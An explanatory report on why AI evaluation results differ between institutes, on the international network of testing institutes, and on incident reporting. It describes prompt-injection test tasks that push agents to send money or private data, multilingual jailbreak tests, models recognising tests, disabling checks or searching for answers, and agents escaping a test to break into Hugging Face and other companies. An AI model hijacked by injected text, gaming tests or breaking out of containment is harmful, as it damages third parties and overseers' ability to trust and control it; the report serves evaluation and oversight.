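The tester then sets up the tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so the tester adds a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. In the joint exercise, the teams removed some of these tools to see how much they mattered. The models succeeded only slightly less often, because they found workarounds, such as starting Python from the command line when the separate Python tool was gone.

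Faults in the test environment may have distorted the results more. Seah and colleagues searched the logs for signs of trouble, such as missing files and timeouts, and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". A more capable model would probably have got past many of these problems, so not every failure in the 40% was the tester's fault. But a tester who repairs the environment will get a higher score than one who doesn't, even with the same model and tasks.

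#### Bringing out the model's full ability

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. In the 2024 pilot, the three institutes tried different prompts on a reading test that included questions the text did not answer. They scored the model using F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing words.

| Institute | Worked examples in the prompt | Instructions | F1 score |
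|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The American testers spent more time improving their prompt and got a score more than nine points above the British one, but neither side made a mistake. Whether the extra work was right depends on the purpose of the test. An institute worried about a determined criminal wants to know the best a model can do, while a company buying a chatbot wants to know how it performs with ordinary prompts.

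A tester who keeps adjusting the prompt on the same questions used for the final score may end up with a prompt that works well only on those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests setting aside 20% to 30% of the questions until the end. It calls failing to separate these from the questions used to adjust the prompt one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

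#### Running the test

During a run, the most important setting is often the limit on how many tokens the model may use. In the third joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no more successes. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it was mostly repeating itself without making progress. A reader in 2025 could reasonably have concluded from these results that 2.5 million tokens was enough.

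A small token budget can understate what newer models can do, so two testers who use different budgets can reach different results. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it would take a skilled person) that the model completes 80% of the time. On hacking tasks, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set took 12 hours, but the increase is too large to dismiss. No model completed UK AISI's 20-hour network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

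UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the evaluation company Irregular, had already warned that testers need large token budgets to understand recent models. But more tokens do not always help. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because it could not check its answers the way it could check whether code worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the value of larger budgets, feedback and parallel attempts varies by benchmark, and recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single score.

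Testers also choose the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. In the third exercise, higher temperatures worsened one model's results and had little effect on the other's. Seah and colleagues name the affected model as Model E in their analysis but Model F in their summary.

Test results can also depend on which company hosts an open model. Some hosts compress the model's parameters to save money, which can make the model less capable. Two institutes that rent the same model from different hosts may therefore be testing slightly different versions of it.

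### Repeated attempts and margins of error

Two testers can correctly report different success rates for the same model if they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. A tester who measures single attempts would report 20%. A tester who counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds would report about 89%, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

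The 89% figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked, and the 20% figure is more relevant if the first failure sets off an alarm.

A set of tasks is more complicated than this single-task example. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but ten attempts would not raise its score. With an average of 20%, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts can be anywhere from 20% to about 89%. In the third joint exercise, Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the Intercode tasks, and Model F did so for 57%. The result for about half of the tasks therefore depended on how the tester counted repeated attempts.

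Testers who count successes in the same way can still get different results by chance. If a model succeeds on 60% of 50 tasks, the standard error is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 0.07, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points. The model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 46% to 74%.

A second tester who chose 50 other tasks of the same kind would have a similar margin of error, and the two scores could differ by up to about 19 points by chance alone. If the press reports that one institute found a model "more dangerous" than another did, the difference could easily be a gap of this size. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, which is expensive when a single attempt can use 50 million tokens. Giving the model more attempts at the same 50 tasks is cheaper than writing new ones, but it doesn't reduce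 the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. In the joint exercise, the uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

### Tests that need a judge

Harmful answers are harder to score than flags because scoring them requires judging whether a response was acceptable. Testers usually use another language model for this because people are slow and expensive. The Network's second joint exercise examined how well models judge responses in different languages.

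The members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, without identifying which model was which.

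Safeguards generally worked a little better in English than in other languages, but not for every kind of harm. On privacy, English responses scored about 8 points below those in the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Attempts to trick the models worked especially well in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where reviewers accepted only about half of at least one model's responses. A tester who worked only in English would have missed this. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in what the models wrote, rather than from inconsistent reviewing.

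The automated judge did much worse in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common problem was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test requires and suggested talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, while the human reviewer thought the response encouraged the user to go ahead.

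Human reviewers can also reach different results because laws differ between countries. Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese responses encountered a prompt meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada at the beginning of 2016. Reviewers in a country with longer copyright terms could mark the same answer as a failure and be just as correct.

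The exercise also included hacking tests on Mistral Large. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 800 attempts at Cybench tasks in English and Korean, and 130,000 responses to a set of questions from France. This time the members agreed on prompts and software before testing, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results that had slowed the pilot.

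#### Fraud and data leaks

The other half of the third exercise tested whether models behave safely when they act as agents. The members wrote or adapted 156 tasks and ran them in each of nine languages. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group was simply easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

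The larger of the two agents passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one about 14% to 35%. These rates are much lower than those in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. Two automated judges also disagreed with human reviewers more often, one in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, again depending on the language. The judges were usually too lenient. If an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question, humans tended to fail it, while a judge might pass it.

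Some agents seemed harder to hijack through hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, at least when the user's own request was innocent. After looking more closely, the Canadian team concluded that these agents were just worse at following Farsi instructions and using the translated tools, and it expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. An institute that reported only the pass rate would have mistaken the agents' poor Farsi for resistance to hijacking.

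A few agents also noticed they were in a simulation. When a tester asked for a fake identity and an application for a US Social Security number, one agent supplied both and described the task as an exercise about a fictional character. It is hard to know whether the agent would have refused outside a test.

### The same test in Singapore and South Korea

The most direct comparison came in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office tasks in which nobody attacks the agent but it can still leak information. In one, the agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that previous meeting mention that the agent's employer is thinking of suing the other company.

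The Singaporean and South Korean institutes contributed six tasks each and agreed on how to score them. They tested the same three models, ran each task ten times per model and used the same automated judge. But each institute built its own software for running the agents. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

| Tasks and model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
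|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's tasks, Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's tasks, Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's tasks, Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was for the two institutes to reproduce each other's results, but the institutes did quite well. In five of the six pairs of results, the two scores are within five points of each other, and both institutes ranked the three models in the same order on both sets of tasks.

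The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, luck would rarely produce a gap of more than about 17. The model leaked nothing in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of South Korea's, so the institutes agreed almost perfectly on whether it was safe, but they disagreed on how often it did the job properly. The differences in software probably caused this. In South Korea's version, for example, an agent had to call a special tool to ask the user a question, while in Singapore's it could just reply.

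Other measures show less agreement. Each task had several criteria for correctness. On South Korea's tasks, Model B met the largest share of these criteria in Singapore's runs, but Model A did in South Korea's. Some of the disagreement comes from how unfinished runs were counted. Singapore left out 17 of its 180 runs on those tasks because the agents had not finished within the limit, while South Korea had no such runs. Model C completed 65% of its remaining runs correctly in Singapore, compared with 50% of its runs in South Korea. Counting the unfinished runs as failures lowers Singapore's figure to 57% and removes more than half of the gap.

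The automated judge was also much more reliable than the ones in the third exercise. In a sample of the runs, it agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of Singapore's criteria and 95.6% of South Korea's. The institutes had written narrow, factual criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". The judge was a different model, which may explain some of the improvement, but it looks like testers can mostly solve the problem of unreliable judging by writing better criteria.

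### What common rules could fix

All four joint tests were studies of testing methods. They covered about ten models at most, many of them anonymous and none an unreleased frontier model. In the second and third exercises, the results on safeguards and agent safety came from a single run in each language. The tests can show how testers come to disagree, but not how often the institutes disagree about the models that matter most.

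There is little public evidence on why two testers reach different results on the same model, because the institutes keep most of their pre-release results confidential. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, with tests of biological, hacking and software skills. UK AISI's software tests had their own methods and results sections. As with Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month earlier, the two institutes published their findings but no experiment in which both ran the same test to compare results.

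Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement common rules would remove, but for simple sets of questions they would probably remove most of it. Sharing code and aligning settings reduced the largest gap on the pilot's maths problems from 6.5 points to 1.6. Rules could also require every tester to state the token budget, the number of attempts, the margin of error and what happened to unfinished runs. This would take little effort and would stop readers from comparing one institute's 20% with another's 89%.

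The reading test is a harder case. A rule could make all three institutes use the same prompt, and their scores would then match. But the institutes still would not know which score best described the model, and a prompt that works well for one model may lower another's score.

For agents, rules would probably fix a smaller part of the problem. The institutes in Singapore and South Korea used the same tasks, scoring criteria and judge, but one of their results still differed by 23 points. They could also have used identical software, but then any flaw in it would have affected both institutes in the same way. Testers don't yet know how to build a simulated office where an agent's behavior reliably predicts what it will do in a real one.

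A rule can also go out of date quickly. If the Network had set a standard budget of 2.5 million tokens in July 2025, it would have been badly underestimating the best models within a year. Seah and colleagues warned that their finding might not hold for more capable models, and suggested testing different limits first. That is sensible, but it leaves each institute to decide when a larger budget is no longer worthwhile.

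The institutes describe the science of testing as unsettled. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agree that tests need clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. They had not settled what to prioritise with limited money, or how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, rather than just the model inside it. Their later guidance covers automated tests of models, but not how to interpret results, test safeguards or deal with the special problems of agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention in the next round.

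Common rules could even hide the problem of models recognising tests. In its guidance, the Network asks testers to report when a model's output identifies the situation as a test. It acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without this appearing in its output, and that measuring this is still an open research question. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, two institutes that follow the same procedure could reach the same wrong result.

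## What the international network of institutes has agreed

The Network, the group behind three of these four joint tests, has ten members and no authority over them. If governments adopt a common approach to testing, it will probably start from what these members have worked out. So far they have agreed on much more about how to run tests than about what to do with the results.

### Two years and a new name

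American officials launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, and the US institute became its first chair. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul statement that led to the Network, were possible members, but the US government announced in September 2024 that the last place would go to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

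The hosts wanted to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. The members chose four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. They also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility, but did not agree on how much risk is too much. The launch announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as deepfakes.

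Shortly before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the members to seek consensus on standards, particularly for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Neither of the Network's two main texts so far covers those frameworks.

In December 2025, at a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the group was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported seeing a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus" of priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* cited long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as reasons for the change.

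Those reasons explain the addition of "measurement" to the name better than the removal of "safety". The most likely explanation for the removal is American politics. The Trump administration distrusted the word and had already removed it from its own institute's name, but it kept the country in the Network, as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes. A less provocative name may have made it easier to stay. Britain probably needed little persuading, since it had dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months before the Americans did.

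The network's stated purpose has also changed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and minimise harm. Their recent texts are mostly about trust and adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Every member presumably has national interests in mind, though few would state them so directly in this kind of announcement.

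### The statement of February 2026

The first of the two main texts came out of the San Diego meeting. It lists eight areas of consensus and five open questions, and UK AISI published it as a blog post. Besides the basic points about objectives, repeatability and uncertainty, the members agreed that testers should:

- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly;
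- check results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short;
- report each evaluation separately and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow;
- consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures.

Few competent testers would object to any of this, which helps explain how representatives of ten governments could agree on it. NIST notes that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The Americans therefore had a good deal of influence over the content, even after giving up the leading role.

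The open questions matter more for dangerous models. One is whether an evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. A high score on a hacking test might matter, for instance, because a gang with no expert could use the model to break into a hospital's network. Without a risk model, a tester can rank models by score but can't tell which scores are cause for concern. The EU already starts its tests from specific threats, but the Network as a whole left the question open.

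Another open question is how much to publish. The members want others to be able to repeat a test, but publishing everything about a test of biological or hacking skills could help an attacker. Canada's institute later proposed a compromise, summarised by UK AISI, in which evaluators would be as open as possible about purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and the details of successful jailbreaks. That seems right, although outsiders will find it hardest to check the results with the most serious implications.

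### The guidance of July 2026

The second text is much more practical. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for third-party evaluators, such as private firms that test models they did not build. It covers how to use existing tests that software can score automatically, from choosing a test to finding out why results look odd.

Its most useful rule is about comparing models. Testers should score outputs in the same way, but they may use different prompts and settings to produce those outputs if they want to know the best each model can do. Under that rule, the American, British and Singaporean institutes could have kept their different prompts in the 2024 reading test. The nine-point gap in scores would have remained, but readers would have known the reason for it, because the institutes would have had to record their prompts and explain the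 choice.

Following the advice to keep 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score makes that score less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and a model gets 60% of them right, scoring all 200 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, while scoring only 50 gives about 14. Testers may use a smaller share for adjusting the prompt when there are plenty of questions, according to a footnote. Evaluators with a small benchmark have to either accept the larger margin of error or bias the score by including questions they used to adjust the prompt.

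Much of the rest is practical advice on avoiding faulty tests. Evaluators should begin with a small run and compare the results with the developer's published scores, because a hosting company may be serving a weakened version of the model. They should keep full logs, including those of any automated judge, and record the exact versions of the model and the code. They should also look for cheating, since models sometimes search for the answers online or disable a check they are failing.

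The guidance leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and a model's tendencies, as well as human uplift studies and tests that need specialist judgement. These make up most of what UK AISI and CAISI do with an unreleased model. For example, UK AISI's simulated network attack tests an agent, and its search for ways around GPT-5's refusals tested safeguards. Starting with the easy part is reasonable for a first document, especially one for newcomers, but the Network does not yet have detailed guidance for the tests most likely to reveal a serious danger.

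Both texts are voluntary, including for members. The guidance could still have some regulatory effect in Europe. According to a footnote, the EU's Code of Practice calls for evaluations that are reproducible and valid outside the test environment, and a developer could use the Network's methods to show that its tests qualify. The EU AI Office is not obliged to accept that evidence.

### Thresholds, access and recognition

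The Network does not set the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. To set one, its members would first have to agree on how to interpret test results. In 2024 they named this as a subject for common approaches, but the 2026 guidance puts it out of scope.

Membership doesn't give an institute the right to access a model either. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make British testers wait. Britain was then the Network's coordinator and the United States was a member, but the Network had no procedure for settling the matter.

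Members also do not have to accept each other's results. Mutual recognition would be difficult without a shared view of what a result means. If two institutes both find that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, one government may consider that alarming and the other tolerable without either making a technical mistake.

There is a case for keeping the Network this weak. Many institutes have no regulatory power, so their staff could not commit their governments to a threshold even if they agreed on one. The Trump administration would also have found it much harder to stay in a body with binding rules. US membership matters a lot because most of the leading closed models are American.

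### Who does the work in a joint test

The published reports on the three joint exercises also show how members divide the work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used these reports to record what each institute did in each exercise, including whether it led or designed any of the work and whether it ran the models itself. The ten members have 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. The table gives the main roles the paper found.

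| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| Britain | Led, ran models | Led hacking tests, ran models | Led hacking tests, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Commented on hacking analysis | Absent |
| Japan | Not recorded | Co-led, translated, ran its own tests | Translated, annotated |
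| Australia | Not recorded | Ran its own tests | Added measures, ran hacking tests |
| France | Not recorded | Supplied a hacking test, annotated | Wrote tasks, ran its own tests |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Translated, annotated | Ran variations, annotated |
| EU | Not recorded | Commented on hacking analysis | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | Not recorded | Translated, annotated | Translated, annotated, read logs |
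| Kenya | Not recorded | Annotated | Wrote tasks, annotated, read logs |

Annotating here means judging whether a model's responses were acceptable. The institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any exercise.

Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In February 2025 its staff judged responses in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. By July they had also written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from the institutes leading the exercise, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules, so the people best able to notice mistakes in Kiswahili had little control over the automated judges. Those judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi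 and Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test does not give an institute the ability to run its own. They recommend that each participant receive direct access to the models and lead some part of the work, including the scoring. However, running everything on one platform avoids the software differences that probably caused the 23-point gap between Singapore and South Korea. A single platform makes sense for comparing languages, but it is the wrong choice for finding out whether a result depends on the platform, or for building up an institute that can test a model its partners have ignored.

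The study has important limits. It relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The report on the 2024 pilot names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records contain no role. Three researchers settled the codes by discussion and did not publish a statistical measure of how often they had first disagreed. Official accounts can also differ. The study lists only Singapore and Britain as leaders of the July exercise, but the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a third. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the study's account that the EU ran some of the hacking tests.

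Most importantly, documents can't show whether an institute was unable to run models or had agreed to do something else. Canada is a rich country with strong AI researchers, yet its record looks much like Kenya's. Both may have chosen to specialise. Kenya does seem to face a constraint, though, since its institute now has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but public records show no dedicated computing power.

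The American absence is equally hard to interpret. US representatives attended the Network's meeting in Vancouver that same month, according to the Australian Government, so the country had not left the Network. The exercise overlapped with the upheaval at the American institute in June 2025, but no public explanation links the two.

### Agreements between pairs of countries

Some members have also made agreements with one another. Britain and Canada announced a partnership on AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) outlines the new version, under which they will regularly compare evaluation methods, work on compatible security standards and use Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports. They are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so joint testing of models is apparently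 still only an idea after more than two years of partnership.

Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia also includes support for the Network, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia's institute was not yet fully set up at the time.

Neither government has published the full terms of these British deals, but the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) shows what such a document can contain. The two countries may exchange tools and methods and do joint research, and they agreed to write a work plan within 180 days. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, provides no money and does not authorise the sharing of classified or sensitive material. Either side can leave with six months'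 notice. The memorandum would already allow the two institutes to test an open model together, but it does not help them get access to a closed one.

### Standards bodies and the companies' forum

Formal technical standards could in principle do more, because a government can write one into law. The main international forum is a committee on AI run jointly by two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National delegations have equal votes, industry leads the work, and the committee decides by consensus. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, reports that the committee had mostly produced standards on terminology and risk management, with little specific to frontier models. The committee can reopen a standard at any time but usually does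 so after five years, whereas a sensible token limit for a hacking test went out of date in about one year.

The brief argues that a small group of like-minded countries can act quickly and would be best placed to set safety thresholds, while a worldwide body is slower but has more legitimacy because its backing is broader. The Network is almost exactly such a small group, but it has avoided setting thresholds.

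NIST is trying to speed up the formal process. Under plans it announced in May 2026, a group of outside organisations will write "zero drafts" of AI testing standards, which are early versions that go to the private-sector bodies nearly finished. That may save some time at the start, but the bodies still have to reach consensus.

The companies work together through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It identifies best practices, supports research and helps members share information. In an August 2025 report on outside assessments, the Forum acknowledged that its members often have different aims and approaches for these assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Its earlier report on tests of dangerous capabilities draws mainly on what its members already do. This is useful to outsiders,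 who rarely see how companies work, but it does little to change existing practice.

### Effects on how institutes test

The joint exercises are the part of the Network's work most likely to have changed how anyone tests. After the pilot, members agreed on prompts and software before they started the next exercise. Between February and July 2025, France, South Korea and the EU went from commenting or annotating to running models themselves. These changes are modest and were confined to the exercises. There is no public evidence that any institute has changed its tests of unreleased models because of something the Network agreed.

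It is too early to judge the July 2026 guidance. It may influence practice partly through the testing platforms it recommends, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. An evaluator who installs either gets standard ways of recording results and handling errors without having to read the guidance closely. The guidance also refers readers to a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on how to analyse logs. Two well-staffed institutes worked out that method and the Network passed it on, which may be a more realistic way to spread good practice than negotiating a method among ten members.

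In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits. That is fair compared with the summit declarations, since the Network's members have at least run tests together. But Adan and colleagues looked for joint exercises up to October 2026 and found none that the Network had published after July 2025. The June 2026 test by Singapore and South Korea involved only those two members.

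## Who learns of test results and incidents

When the Network's members test an open model together, they publish a report. When an institute tests an unreleased commercial model, it usually discusses the results privately with the developer, and other governments may hear about the test much later or not at all.

### Where a finding goes after a test

The developer normally hears of findings first, because only the developer can repair a closed model. For example, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that UK AISI found in GPT-5 before release. The institute can also inform its own government. Sharing findings further depends on which countries have agreed to it. The American institute received the British findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Britain's renewed partnership with Canada allows the two countries to share sensitive reports over intelligence channels. It is unclear whether smaller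 members of the Network, such as Kenya, ever see such findings.

The terms of access are mostly secret too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The paper is mainly about private assessors. Government institutes have more bargaining power, but UK AISI and CAISI also depend on the developer's consent, so readers of their published work can't tell whether a company asked them to leave something out.

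UK AISI has released detailed results on some models' hacking skills, but ministers won't say which models it is testing. In its first public statement on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's published evaluation of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and other models could sustain a long cyberattack. OpenAI said the incident implied that these skills also work on real systems.

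CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models but has not published one of a new American model since June 2026. The US testing framework was also still unpublished in September.

The EU AI Office doesn't need a developer's consent to see documents. According to Lawfare, it can demand material such as model reports and summaries of training data. But the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and it doesn't require the office to publish its evaluations. So far, the office is not publicly known to have evaluated a frontier model.

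### A published test and a confidential one

UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April gave the length of the simulated network attack, the token limit and the number of successes. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, from which a reader can work out that its true success rate is plausibly between about 7% and 65%. Another institute could build a similar exercise and compare results.

More was at stake in CAISI's tests of Fable 5 because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model in June. The public knows about these tests only from Anthropic's report that CAISI found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The number of attempts, the kinds of attack and the definition of a failure are unknown.

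Outsiders therefore can't tell whether CAISI disagreed with the Commerce Department, whether the two looked at different things, or whether Anthropic passed on only the most flattering part. Foreign governments may have been no better informed, even though their citizens had lost access. Keeping the attack methods secret was reasonable, but publishing the number of attempts and successes would have helped attackers very little.

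### Duties to report incidents

Developers share most test results by choice, but some laws require them to report incidents.

| | EU | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or violations of fundamental rights; the Code of Practice also covers cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Similar to California |
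| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | The state's new AI oversight office |
| Sharing abroad | Allowed with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | The act names state bodies and the federal government, but no foreign ones | Unclear |

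A report filed in California could thus reach Washington, but it would probably reach London only if Washington forwarded it.

The European reporting duty is vague about how serious an incident has to be. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that a model which behaves in unintended ways without causing measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, but companies can't tell from a template whether they have to use it.

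California's duty to report incidents is narrow. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* says reportable incidents include autonomous cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour by a model. But under the act, a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Deception counts only if it makes such a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Most break-ins by an AI agent would fall well below the threshold for a catastrophe.

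All three duties apply to developers. UK AISI disclosed in August that models had taken unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests, but none of these laws would have required the institute to report them.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face intrusion, and when

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

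According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored, contacted the company again, and learned that Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

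The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it of the incident, but gave no details, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported the same day that the White House was monitoring the incident. It is unclear who informed the White House, or when, and whether OpenAI told any other foreign government before it told the public.

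#### Did the EU learn of it from a blog post?

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Commission officials gave a different account. Foo (2026) quotes one who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. (Anthropic had announced the day before that Claude models had hacked into three companies during tests.) The officials were better placed to know than Benifei, but they also had a reason to deny that they had learned of an incident from a blog post. Both accounts could be true if the Commission didn't tell Parliament.

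The Commission could have had at most a day or so of warning before OpenAI published on 21 July, because OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents only on 20 July. If the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July and met the deadline.

#### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Lawyers disagree about whether the reporting duty applied. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the Act treats a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to the exemption and to the reporting duty's link to market access. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but future ones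 may not be.

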